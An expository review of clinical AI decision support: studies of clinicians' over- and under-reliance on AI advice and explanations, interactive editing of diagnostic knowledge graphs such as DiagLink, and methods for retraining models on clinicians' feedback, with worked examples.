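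The explanations in the JAMA trial should have made the model's bias easy to spot, because they showed that it relied on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw them were still 9.1 percentage points less accurate than they were unaided, which was not significantly better than the 11.3-point drop without explanations. Evidently, many did not recognize the explanations as a warning.

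The form of the explanation may matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms.

| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and reasons were both wrong |
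|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first | 2.5 points, not significant | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, but their data give this limited support. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also followed right diagnoses with sound reasons about as often (91% against 90%). Part of the gain came from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when asked to reason in steps. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.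 A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning itself helped radiologists.

The result for ranked lists deserves more attention from people who build graph-based tools, because most of those tools produce such lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops looking for others. The woman with the forgotten antibiotic was such a case, because the correct diagnosis was on nobody's list. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only seven of the 20 cases in this format, and in four or five in the other formats, so the comparison partly reflects different patients.

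Sources can mislead clinicians, just as reasons can. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language-model tool that searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers, judged whether each passage supported them, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their acceptance rate was 64.3% and resistance rate 64.6%, which together are well above chance.

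Physicians were more likely to accept CORA's answer, right or wrong, when they thought that at least one passage supported it. They then accepted 77% of its corrections, but when they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they thought that no passage supported CORA's answer, they accepted 34% of its corrections and kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases.

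Forty-eight decisions is a small sample, and the citations were not assigned at random. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because they already believed the answer. But the study still gives reason to doubt that clinicians will catch errors by checking sources, because it made every physician check every passage, and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences.

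Chanda and colleagues think the trouble comes from passages that are on topic but don't settle the question. A graph's explanation paths can have the same fault. For example, a paper confirming that dry cough is a symptom of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis supports that edge well, but it doesn't help distinguish the disease from scarring caused by amiodarone. Sources that help tell the leading diagnoses apart are more useful to show.

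Evidence about AI explanations in real use is still poor. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, narrowed 13,860 search results to 82 studies in which suitable people had evaluated explanations from a working model. Of the 274 healthcare papers that reached the last round of screening, 84 had no user study. The reviewers consider the practical value of these explanations unproven. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase trust, including trust in wrong recommendations.

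### Ignoring good advice

Some clinicians barely respond to AI advice, though much of the worry is about clinicians following it blindly. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, first alone and then with an AI's rating beside their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on five lesions and told participants that it was about 80% accurate.

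The dermatologists accepted 10% of the AI's corrections and rejected 86% of its wrong advice. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

The two rates add up to about 96%, which is no better than coin-tossing, so the high resistance is not evidence of good judgement. The dermatologists gave up right answers slightly more often than they corrected wrong ones. The scoring explains some of this, because ratings between 41 and 60 counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion lost a correct answer, while one who started at 20 had to pass 60 to gain one. The researchers also set the AI's displayed confidence at random, so participants had no hint about which answers to doubt.

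Clinicians can safely fall back on their own judgement only where that judgement is good. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that physicians without AI chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time in an experiment with difficult cases.

A JAMA article from August 2026, which epocrates summarises in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), argues that a physician's supervision may sometimes make an AI's decisions worse. It reports that 75% of studies of algorithmic advice found reluctance to follow algorithms, with the strongest reluctance among experts. Two of the article's four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care, and nearly all the data come from written or simulated cases. The reluctance itself is well documented, however, and it causes patients to miss out on correct diagnoses from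 the tool.

### What seniority changes

Senior clinicians are usually less likely to change their judgments in response to advice, so they follow less bad advice but also miss out on good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures on bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

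| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings more than doubled with experience, but more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were still wrong. These figures are not resistance rates, because the readers gave no first answer before seeing the advice, but the drop in accuracy is so large that there is little doubt the suggestions caused it.

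Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that experienced primary care physicians kept their accuracy when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more years in practice accepted slightly fewer of the AI's corrections, but those with up to five years gained about as much accuracy from the AI as the rest.

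Ability and confidence may matter more than years of experience. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations helped weak but confident students most, with a net gain of 9.9 points, while strong students with appropriate doubts lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. A tool could therefore raise a group's average while misleading its most careful members. Jackson and colleagues found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, but not consistently. This evidence is too weak to justify showing different screens to juniors and seniors, but it is a good reason to report separately how often each group accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

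### Remedies

Designers can try to help clinicians judge an AI's advice by telling them how far to trust it or by making them weigh the evidence themselves. *Show me the evidence* (2026) draws this distinction for fact-checking, and it fits diagnosis reasonably well.

**Confidence.** A tool's confidence is calibrated if about 70% of the diagnoses it marks as 70% likely turn out to be right. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a related signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in the advice for three of them. Some physicians also saw a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a score and a traffic light for each case based on the average rating from three language models of different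 makes. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best direct evidence for any remedy here, since the trial randomised physicians and planted errors. It has two weaknesses. The headline score combines cases with and without errors, so it can't distinguish better rejection of wrong advice from better acceptance of correct advice. Also, three models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted into a fourth model's answer, but they may well share a mistake that all of them learned from similar text, and the light would then be green for the most dangerous errors.

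Khanna and colleagues got a worse result when they showed the AI's own probabilities. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if the advice included percentages and by 3.1 points if it didn't. The students may have thought the explanation resolved the doubt expressed by the percentage. An independent check therefore looks more promising than the model's own probabilities. A system like DiagLink could provide a crude one by marking any diagnosis that only the graph or only the language model proposed, though nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

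The way an AI's accuracy is described can also affect how often people accept its wrong advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes a simulated task in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. On samples where the AI gave misleading advice, people told that it was "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told it was "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. The warning did not seem to affect performance when the AI was right. It takes up only one line on a screen, but the task was far simpler than a diagnosis.

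**Evidence against the diagnosis.** There is little direct evidence that showing the GP what doesn't fit a diagnosis helps, though the idea is appealing. Spitzer and colleagues' ranked lists contained some counter-arguments, but in the example they print, these were aimed at the lower-ranked diagnoses, which made the first one look stronger. A fairer test would put the objections beside the leading diagnosis. For the breathless man, the line would be "takes amiodarone, which can cause the same scarring". A graph-based tool is well suited to producing that line if its graph has an edge linking the drug to the scarring.

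The dog X-ray and face-matching studies suggested that people who answer before seeing the advice are more likely to keep their own answer, whether it is right or wrong. Answering first doesn't determine the balance between right answers kept and wrong answers kept. The dermatologists and CORA's physicians all answered first, and their acceptance rates were 10% and 64%, respectively.

The 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice contained errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it wasn't enough to prevent this. Training that includes the tool's actual mistakes seems more useful than a general course. A GP who has worked through ten old cases and seen the tool miss two drug reactions has specific evidence about when to doubt it. Vinas and colleagues' results suggest that someone should point out the pattern to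 her, because she may not find it from the outcomes alone.

An AI can also withhold advice when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* raises the possibility that experts, who tend to ignore even good advice, would accept more of it from a system that sometimes gives none. A GP could mistake silence for approval, as with alerts that appear only on disagreement, so the screen would have to show that the tool is not giving advice.

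## Letting clinicians test and correct the graph

If a diagnostic tool lets a GP change its graph, she can do more than reject a diagnosis she doubts. She can make a what-if edit, a temporary change to the graph or the patient's data, to see how the prediction responds, for example whether the ranking depends on one doubtful link. If the link is wrong, she can correct it permanently, which also affects later patients. Both kinds of change may consist of deleting one line on the screen, so the software has to distinguish between them.

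| Change | Example | Whom it affects | Who should be able to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What-if edit | Hide the cough and rank the diseases again | Nobody, after the user closes the screen | Any clinician who can open the record |
| Correction to the patient's record | Add an antibiotic the patient had forgotten | This patient | The treating doctor |
| Correction to the shared graph | Join the antibiotic to the lung disease it causes | Every later patient whose case leads to that part of the graph | A specialist, with a second specialist's approval |

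A what-if edit needs no approval because closing the screen undoes it, but it needs a label. If the GP hides a finding, takes a phone call and comes back to a ranking without heart failure, she should see at once that the ranking is for an edited case. The software should also block copying that ranking into the record.

### Changing a patient's graph and predicting again

*CLARUS* (2024) describes a platform for what-if edits to the input of a graph neural network. Each graph is a network of one patient's proteins, with edges between proteins that interact. According to *Explainable AI Methods for Multi-Omics Analysis* (2024), the data come from cancer patients, and one task is to tell a type of kidney cancer from other cancers. The user works through these steps:

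1. Select a dataset and open a patient's network.
2. Look at the relevance values that an explanation program such as GNNExplainer has given each gene and interaction.
3. Delete or add a node or an edge.
4. Have the model predict again, and compare the new prediction with the old one.
5. If desired, retrain the whole model on the altered graph data.

Unlike the other actions, retraining changes the model's learned weights and therefore its predictions for other patients. If a user deletes an edge and retrains the model, they can no longer tell whether the prediction changed because of the deleted edge or the new weights. A hospital that wants this feature should keep it well away from the button that reruns the prediction.

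The CLARUS website limits users to datasets that the developers have prepared and to networks with one kind of node, so it could not handle a knowledge graph of drugs, symptoms and diseases.

Singh and Mukherjea (2025), in *InteractiveGNNExplainer*, describe a similar tool that recalculates the prediction and its explanation after every edit. They demonstrated it on networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the model predicts each paper's topic. In one case, the model had misclassified a theory paper as one on neural networks. It had made the same mistake with three of the paper's four neighbours, and the explanation program rated all four links about equally important. When Singh and Mukherjea deleted the link to one of the misclassified neighbours, the model classified the paper correctly.

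No clinicians took part in that work, and the abstract of *CLARUS* describes a prototype but reports no test with clinicians. In *A Prototype of an Interactive Clinical Decision Support System with Counterfactual Explanations*, Liedeker and Cimiano (2023) describe a tool closer to one a doctor could use. Their Bayesian network has 36 variables and helps to distinguish epilepsy, fainting and psychogenic seizures in people who have blacked out. The doctor enters findings one at a time, sees the probabilities change, and can ask how much another finding would change them. The program also shows which findings would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. It was right in about 80% of cases, but the study with epilepsy specialists was still being planned. None of these projects measured whether what-if edits help a doctor reach the right diagnosis.

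### What a changed prediction tells the clinician

In the patient-similarity graph, the breathless man's score for scarring was 0.5, partly because one neighbour scored 0.9. If the GP deletes the link to that neighbour, the other four average 0.525 and the man's score falls to 0.46. In a practice that refers patients at 0.5, deleting the link would cancel his referral, although his lungs have not changed. The GP has learned that the model's answer depends heavily on one other patient, which is a good reason to check whether the two men are really alike.

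The theory paper is a stronger warning, because deleting a correct link fixed the prediction. The link was a genuine citation between it and another theory paper, which the model had misclassified. Anyone who saved that edit would have removed a true citation from the graph to correct one prediction.

Singh and Mukherjea write that users can observe causal impacts in this way, but these are impacts on the model's output and don't identify the cause of a disease. If the GP removes an antibiotic from a patient's drug list on the screen, drug-induced scarring may drop down the ranking. This doesn't show whether the patient's lungs would improve if she stopped taking the antibiotic, because a model trained on which findings occur together has not learned the effects of stopping a drug. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) warns that explanation programs based on association are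 prone to spurious correlations. It describes an alternative that first builds a model of cause and effect among the nodes, though the answers can only be as good as that model.

An unchanged prediction can mislead too. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Neural Networks in Patient Outcome Prediction*, by Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, used a patient-similarity graph of 351 people, 182 of whom had Alzheimer's disease. For each person, a program found the most similar person with the opposite prediction and copied over that person's measurements one at a time until the prediction flipped. In 8% to 14% of cases, depending on the order of copying, the prediction stayed the same even after all 600 measurements had been copied. The program never changed the graph's edges, so the original neighbours still influenced the prediction. A GP who corrected a blood result in such a tool and saw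 the same prediction might wrongly conclude that the result was unimportant. The software should choose a patient's neighbours again whenever her data change.

Some edits create graphs that could not describe a real patient, and a model's predictions on such graphs are of little use. Singh and Mukherjea's tool, for example, gives a new node either copied features or zeros. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) compared programs that automatically search for small edits that change a prediction. One simple method tried every combination of up to two deletions and two additions and often produced implausible graphs. All the tests used benchmark data, such as molecules and citation networks.

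Their paper also gives a medical example, in which a model predicts that drugs A and B are safe together but would instead predict a raised risk of hypersensitivity if A interacted with a third drug, C. For a patient who already takes C, this is a reason to investigate whether A and C interact, but not evidence that they do.

### DiagLink's editing cycle

DiagLink gives experts a separate screen for lasting corrections to the shared graph. The cycle has seven steps:

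1. **Trigger.** For each disease that the language model or the graph has proposed, the software checks the surrounding part of the graph. It adds the disease to the experts' worklist if the graph lacks it, if no earlier case has used that part of the graph, or if the last expert review is older than a set limit.
2. **Draft.** The language model writes a description of the disease from its name and any current neighbours in the graph. A template asks for a definition, core symptoms, warning signs, the usual course and treatments.
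3. **Revision.** An expert corrects errors, adds what is missing, such as a rare but dangerous sign, and decides when the text is complete.
4. **Extraction.** The language model turns the approved text into edges.
5. **Duplicate check.** The software discards any edge that repeats an existing one or is very similar to it in meaning.
6. **Graph review.** The expert sees the new edges highlighted against the dimmed old ones, and can delete, relabel or add edges.
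7. **Merge.** The new edges join the shared graph with the reviewer's name and the time, and later cases use them.

Letting the expert edit prose before anyone works on the graph's edges is a good idea because doctors are used to reading descriptions of diseases. The triggers are weaker because a wrong diagnosis doesn't set off any of them. If the language model and the graph both miss a disease, it never reaches the worklist, however many patients have it. A developer could add a fourth trigger for cases where the final diagnosis was missing from the software's list.

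The duplicate check could also discard the wrong edge. "Drug X treats condition Y" and "drug X worsens condition Y" are worded so similarly that the software may score them as duplicates. It would then drop the new statement and keep the old one, which is dangerous if the expert was correcting the old one. A safer rule would ask the expert to review any two statements that link the same drug and condition by different relations.

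### One correction and its side effects

The woman who takes nitrofurantoin every night illustrates the effect of a lasting correction. The software left nitrofurantoin lung disease out of her possible diagnoses because the invented graph put it two edges from each symptom. Suppose her pharmacy has now supplied the name of the antibiotic, and the developers have changed the software to count drugs as findings, which DiagLink's score does not do. An expert then adds two edges to nitrofurantoin lung disease, one from the drug and one from cough.

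The disease now scores 1 for the drug, 1 for cough and ½ for breathlessness, for a total of 2.5. The last column of the table shows the scores after the edit for a patient with the same two symptoms who has never taken nitrofurantoin.

| Disease | Before the edit | After it, for the woman | After it, for a patient not on the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin lung disease | 1.0, but not a candidate | 2.5 | 1.5 |
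| Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | 2.0 | 2.33 | 2.0 |
| Heart failure | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.33 |

The right diagnosis now ranks first for the woman. But idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis has also gained a third of a point, although the expert did not edit it. The gain comes from nitrofurantoin, which had no edges before. A path of three edges now leads from the drug to nitrofurantoin lung disease, then to cough, then to idiopathic fibrosis. This is medically backwards, because a drug that scars the lungs should count against idiopathic fibrosis. Heart failure gains a quarter of a point from an equally meaningless path.

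The lead is only 0.17. If the expert had added the drug edge but not the cough edge, idiopathic fibrosis would still have come first, by 2.33 to 2.0.

The edit also affects patients who have not taken the drug, because the graph now ranks nitrofurantoin lung disease above heart failure for every patient with cough and breathlessness. DiagLink passes on only the graph's top three diseases, so in a larger graph nitrofurantoin lung disease could displace the disease the patient actually has. The language model would probably give nitrofurantoin lung disease a low rating if the history mentioned no antibiotic, but it could not rate the displaced disease unless it had proposed that disease itself.

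A more complete correction has worse unintended effects. Suppose the expert also joins breathlessness to nitrofurantoin lung disease. The woman's score for that disease rises to 3.0, well ahead of the others, but for patients not on the drug it rises to 2.0, level with idiopathic fibrosis. All three new edges are medically true, and the problem comes from the formula, which only counts steps. If the software excluded paths that run through another disease, the woman's scores for idiopathic fibrosis and heart failure would return to 2.0 and 1.33, and nitrofurantoin lung disease would keep its lead. That rule would not help patients who don't take the drug.

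An expert who checks only whether each edge is true will find none of this. A team can find it by running the same set of old cases with confirmed diagnoses through the graph before and after each edit, then listing the cases in which the candidates or their order changed. For this edit, the set should include breathless patients with heart failure as well as patients with drug reactions. A specialist can read a dozen changed cases in an hour, but nobody can read all 4 million edges of PrimeKG.

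### Keeping versions and undoing an edit

DiagLink records who made each change and when, so the hospital knows whom to ask about it. To let the hospital also undo a change, the software should mark an edge as withdrawn instead of erasing it, number each version of the graph, and store the version number with every diagnosis. If a hospital discovers in June that an edge added in March was wrong, it can then find the patients whose rankings came from versions that contained the edge.

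Restoring the March version would discard every good edit made since. It is usually better to withdraw only the faulty edge and rerun the old cases, because later edits may have depended on it. If the developers have since retrained a model on the graph, its weights will still reflect the edge. Removing the edge also can't undo treatment already given, so someone has to review the affected patients.

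The reason for an edit is worth storing too. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2024) built *SLInterpreter*, a tool for cancer researchers who look for pairs of genes that a cancer cell cannot survive losing together. They first interviewed four researchers and two physicians, one of whom complained that there was no way to fix a model's obvious mistakes. An expert can use the tool to remove a whole pattern of implausible paths from a knowledge graph, write a memo about the removal and retrain the model. In the case study, a biologist questioned paths involving the sense of smell and checked how common they were before choosing how broad a pattern to remove.

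Jiang and colleagues evaluated the tool with that case study and expert interviews. Their aim of making explanations increasingly match what specialists know is reasonable. But if specialists delete every path that looks wrong to them, they will end up with explanations they agree with, whether or not the predictions have improved. They may also delete a path that points to a rare disease nobody had considered.

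### Disagreement, old facts and easy approval

Two lung specialists may disagree about whether cough is typical enough of nitrofurantoin lung disease to justify an edge. DiagLink's score doesn't allow a compromise, because an edge either exists or doesn't. In the worked example, that decision determines which disease ranks first for the woman. The software could show a disputed edge with both specialists' names and reasons, but leave it out of the scoring until a third specialist decides. Running the old cases with and without the edge would show the specialists how much the dispute matters.

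Outdated facts can survive a review. The language model drafts its description partly from the disease's current neighbours in the graph, so an outdated edge can be repeated in the new text. The screen then highlights new edges and dims old ones, which draws the expert's attention away from the edges most likely to be out of date. A review triggered by the time limit should highlight the oldest edges instead.

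The reviews also take time. Zhou and colleagues expect the experts' workload to fall as more diseases go through the cycle, but reviews expire, so diseases come back for review. If 2,000 of PrimeKG's roughly 17,000 diseases came up as candidates each year, and reviews expired after a year, the experts would have about eight reviews every working day. One of the specialists who advised on DiagLink suggested connecting the cycle to existing sources of medical knowledge to improve the updates and reduce the workload.

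Every approved draft adds edges. These crowd the screen, and once most diseases are one or two steps from most symptoms, adding up distances hardly separates the diseases. A reviewer should therefore be free to reject an edge that is true but useless for diagnosis, such as one between tiredness and yet another disease.

The most serious danger is probably that experts will approve drafts too easily. Experts with eight drafts to review may pass a fluent one unchanged, much as the physicians who tested CORA tended to accept wrong answers that came with a relevant-looking source. In DiagLink, the language model that writes the drafts also extracts the edges, proposes diagnoses and rates them. If the model is wrong about a disease and the reviewer misses it, the error enters the graph as a verified fact under a doctor's name. In the next case, the model's output will match the graph, and the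 physician will take the match for independent confirmation.

To make this less likely, the software could require a source for every new edge, and a different model could write the drafts. The team could also plant a few known errors in the drafts, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove them all before the merge. This would be a quick way to check whether a reviewer who approves nearly every draft unchanged is getting excellent drafts or has stopped reading them.

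No one yet knows whether a graph maintained in this way gets better or worse over the years. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect of the edits would take long observation in real use, which was beyond their prototype study. Their trial couldn't have measured it either, because the physicians had the same underlying graph whether they used DiagLink or the separate tools. A hospital could get an early answer by saving a copy of the graph on the first day and running each month's new patients through both that copy and the edited graph.

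## Retraining a model on clinicians' feedback

Retraining uses clinicians' feedback to adjust a model's weights, which affect every patient's prediction. It is harder to inspect and undo than an edit to a knowledge graph. Retraining can use five kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the clinician does | What the software records | How the weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected label or outline | Changes "idiopathic" to "drug-induced", or redraws the edge of a tumour | The case with its new label | The new label becomes more probable |
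| Answer to a query | Diagnoses a case that the model picked out | The case with its label | The same, but the model chose the case |
| Corrected explanation | Marks a piece of evidence as irrelevant | The mark, next to the label | The prediction depends less on that evidence |
| Choice between two outputs | Picks the better answer | Both answers and the winner | The winner's score rises relative to the loser's |
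| Override | Does something other than what the tool advised | The advice and the action | It depends on the reason |

Most of the evidence on retraining models with feedback comes from language models. The main studies of clinicians steering a model used a small table of diabetes data. The methods for graph neural networks come from research on algorithms, with no results from clinics.

### Corrected labels and outlines

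In a patient-similarity graph, a correction replaces the label of one node. Tissue graphs allow two kinds of correction because, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues explain, a model can make a prediction for each node or for the whole graph. A pathologist who corrects a slide's diagnosis supplies one label for a graph of thousands of nuclei. Redrawing the tumour's outline takes longer, but it supplies a label for every nucleus between the old and new outlines, which gives the model far more to learn from.

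The breathless man's score for scarring was ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.5, where 0.4 is his own score and 0.6 is his neighbours' average. Call the two weights a and b. A lung specialist confirms that he has scarring, so the right score is 1. If training measures the error as (1 − score)², one step changes the weights like this:

new a = a + 2 × step size × (1 − score) × own score

new b = b + 2 × step size × (1 − score) × neighbours' average

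With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 0.54, b becomes 0.56, and the man's score rises to 0.552. Another patient, whose own score is 0.1 and whose neighbours average 0.9, also had a score of 0.5, and his rises to 0.558. His lungs look nearly clear and nobody reviewed his case, yet his score rose more than that of the man the specialist examined. A real network takes many small steps over thousands of cases, so a single correction has a smaller effect, but it still affects every patient's score.

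A wrong correction can also spread to other patients. When labels are scarce, developers often train a model on the few they have, use it to label the remaining patients, and then train on both sets. A mistaken diagnosis at one patient's node could then become the provisional label for similar patients.

### Which cases to ask about

Specialists have little time, so a tool that requests labels should ask where the answer would teach it most. The usual measure of a model's doubt is entropy, in bits:

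H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When the model gives a disease probability p, the prediction's entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.08 bits at p = 0.99. If the tool can ask a clinician only one question, it should ask about the patient at 0.5.

The formula measures how uncertain the model is, which is a poor guide in two situations. If the model is uncertain because the patient's drug list is blank, a specialist reading the same record will be uncertain too, and somebody should ring the pharmacy instead. Confident mistakes are worse. Suppose a model gives the woman on nitrofurantoin a 95% probability of idiopathic fibrosis. Her case scores only 0.29 bits and goes near the bottom of the queue, although it is the one where the model most needs correcting. Some of the questions should therefore be about randomly chosen patients. Unlike the uncertain cases, the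 random ones also give a fair estimate of the model's accuracy.

In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) suggest another way to find such cases. They train several models that are about equally accurate but rely on different evidence, and propose giving priority to the cases on which the models disagree. A model that relies on the scan and one that relies on the drug list might well disagree about the woman, even if each assigns its own prediction a high probability.

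A patient's position in the graph also matters. Five near-identical neighbours, each with a predicted probability of 0.5, have a total entropy of 5 bits by the formula, but diagnosing one would probably resolve most of the uncertainty about the others. The tool should therefore spread its questions across the graph and favour patients with many links. It should also show what effect the answers had, as the pathologists who tried Impetus wanted.

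### Correcting the reasons for a prediction

A model can give the right diagnosis for a bad reason, and a corrected label does nothing about that. Ross and colleagues let an expert mark evidence as irrelevant, and they add a penalty for relying on it:

loss = error in the diagnosis + λ × sum of (sensitivity to each marked item)² + a small term that keeps the weights small

Sensitivity is how much the logarithm of the prediction changes when the item changes slightly. The number λ sets the weight of the reasons relative to the answers.

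The penalty was tested on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, the model scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test. The penalty overcame this problem. In a simpler test with coloured squares, marks on 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to make the model switch to another rule.

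The paper's medical example shows a limit of the method. An earlier model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk, because hospitals had given those patients better care. If a doctor marked asthma as irrelevant, the model would stop treating it as protective. But it still wouldn't learn that asthma raises the risk, because the penalty can only make the model ignore a feature.

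For graph neural networks, *MEGAN* (2022) describes a method by Gao and colleagues that compares the importance the model gives each node and edge with a reference explanation, and adds the average difference to the loss. This can raise or lower the importance the model gives to evidence. In *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (2024), each training graph comes with the part that explains its label marked, and the method uses that part to generate more training examples. For example, a pathologist could circle the dividing nuclei on a slide, and the software could vary the rest of the tissue while keeping the diagnosis.

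Marking an edge may have effects the clinician did not intend. In the small patient graph, the man's score is a × his own score + b × the average of his five neighbours' scores. Suppose the GP marks the link to the neighbour at 0.9 as irrelevant. The score's sensitivity to that neighbour is b/5, so the penalty is λ × (b/5)², and training can reduce it only by lowering b, which weakens every link for every patient. A graph attention network, which computes a separate weight for each edge from the data at its two ends, could learn a narrower correction, such as discounting links between people who share only their age and blood counts.

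Interfaces for collecting clinicians' feedback have developed much faster than the evidence on their effects. For example, *Explanation-Driven Interventions for Artificial Intelligence Model Customization* (Esposito, Calvano and colleagues, 2025) describes Rhino-Cyt, an image reader that sorts cells from the nose into nine types to help diagnose inflammation and allergy. The doctor sees the proposed type with a written justification and can change either, and the software logs the edits for retraining. The paper presents a design without a user study or accuracy figures, and lists the effect on performance and workload among the things still to measure. It also describes the adaptation as direct and in real time in one table and as indirect and gradual in another. The difference matters to a hospital because a model that changes as soon as a doctor edits a sentence has not been tested in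 its new form.

When a model's written justification accurately describes its rules, as it can with a decision tree, a doctor's edit to the text can change the rule itself. With a deep network, the edit becomes another training example, and the model may learn to write the justification the doctor prefers without changing how it classifies cells.

Tissue graphs could give doctors something better to correct than an edge that records only distance. In *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks*, Farace di Villaforesta, Magister and colleagues (2023) trained a graph network on breast tissue slides and grouped the nuclei the network treated alike. The central cells in one group appeared to be dividing, a sign of cancer that a pathologist would recognise. They propose that experts name the groups and check how much each one counts towards the diagnosis, but they didn't try this with experts.

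### Letting clinicians change the training data

The largest set of experiments with clinicians tested a tool that lets them edit a model's training data. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) reports three studies with a total of 174 healthcare experts. The model predicted type 2 diabetes from a public table of eight measurements for each of 768 women, so it used neither graphs nor images. Participants could drop a measurement, cut off extreme values or accept automatic repairs, then retrain the model and see its new accuracy.

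Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *EXMOS*, report the first two studies. In the first, seventy people had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as much as they could. One group saw explanations of the data, such as how many values were missing or extreme. Another saw explanations of the model, such as which measurements counted most, and a third saw both. Of those who saw both, 88.8% raised the accuracy, compared with 59.25% of those who saw only the data explanations and 40% of those who saw only the model explanations. Thirty more people then tried the tool in interviews. More than half thought explanations of the model were not enough on their own, partly because they already had views about which measurements mattered.

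The third study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), compared manual editing with automatic repairs among 74 people. Of those who edited by hand, 84% raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of the others. The manual group clicked more, but retrained the model about as often and trusted the system about as much.

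These results are weaker evidence of better models than they seem. In the first study, participants saw the model's accuracy on its test set and kept whichever version scored highest. If a useless edit has a 40% chance of raising that accuracy by luck, someone who tries three such edits and keeps the best will raise it 78% of the time. Nobody tested the chosen versions on a separate set of patients.

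The group that saw both kinds of explanation may also have been unusually patient. Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the tasks or the questions, which left 18 in this group and 25 and 27 in the other two. If the groups started at about equal size, this one, which reported the heaviest workload, lost around a dozen people. Most participants in all three studies were under 30, and many were nurses or still in training.

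The comparison between manual and automatic editing is sounder, because both groups worked under the same rules. It gives some reason to think clinicians' knowledge helps with cleaning data. One participant who edited by hand still called it "too risky" to change medical data directly, and Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that peers approve changes and that the software be able to reverse them.

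### Choosing between two answers

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. The standard way of learning from such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the choices people made.

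A graph neural network that scores diagnoses can use the formula directly. If it gives idiopathic fibrosis 1.5 and drug-induced scarring 0.5, the formula implies a 27% chance that a specialist will prefer the second. If she does, training raises the second score and lowers the first. The specialist only has to judge which of the two is likelier. But if the patient actually has heart failure, her choice still raises the score of a wrong diagnosis, so the screen needs a "neither" button.

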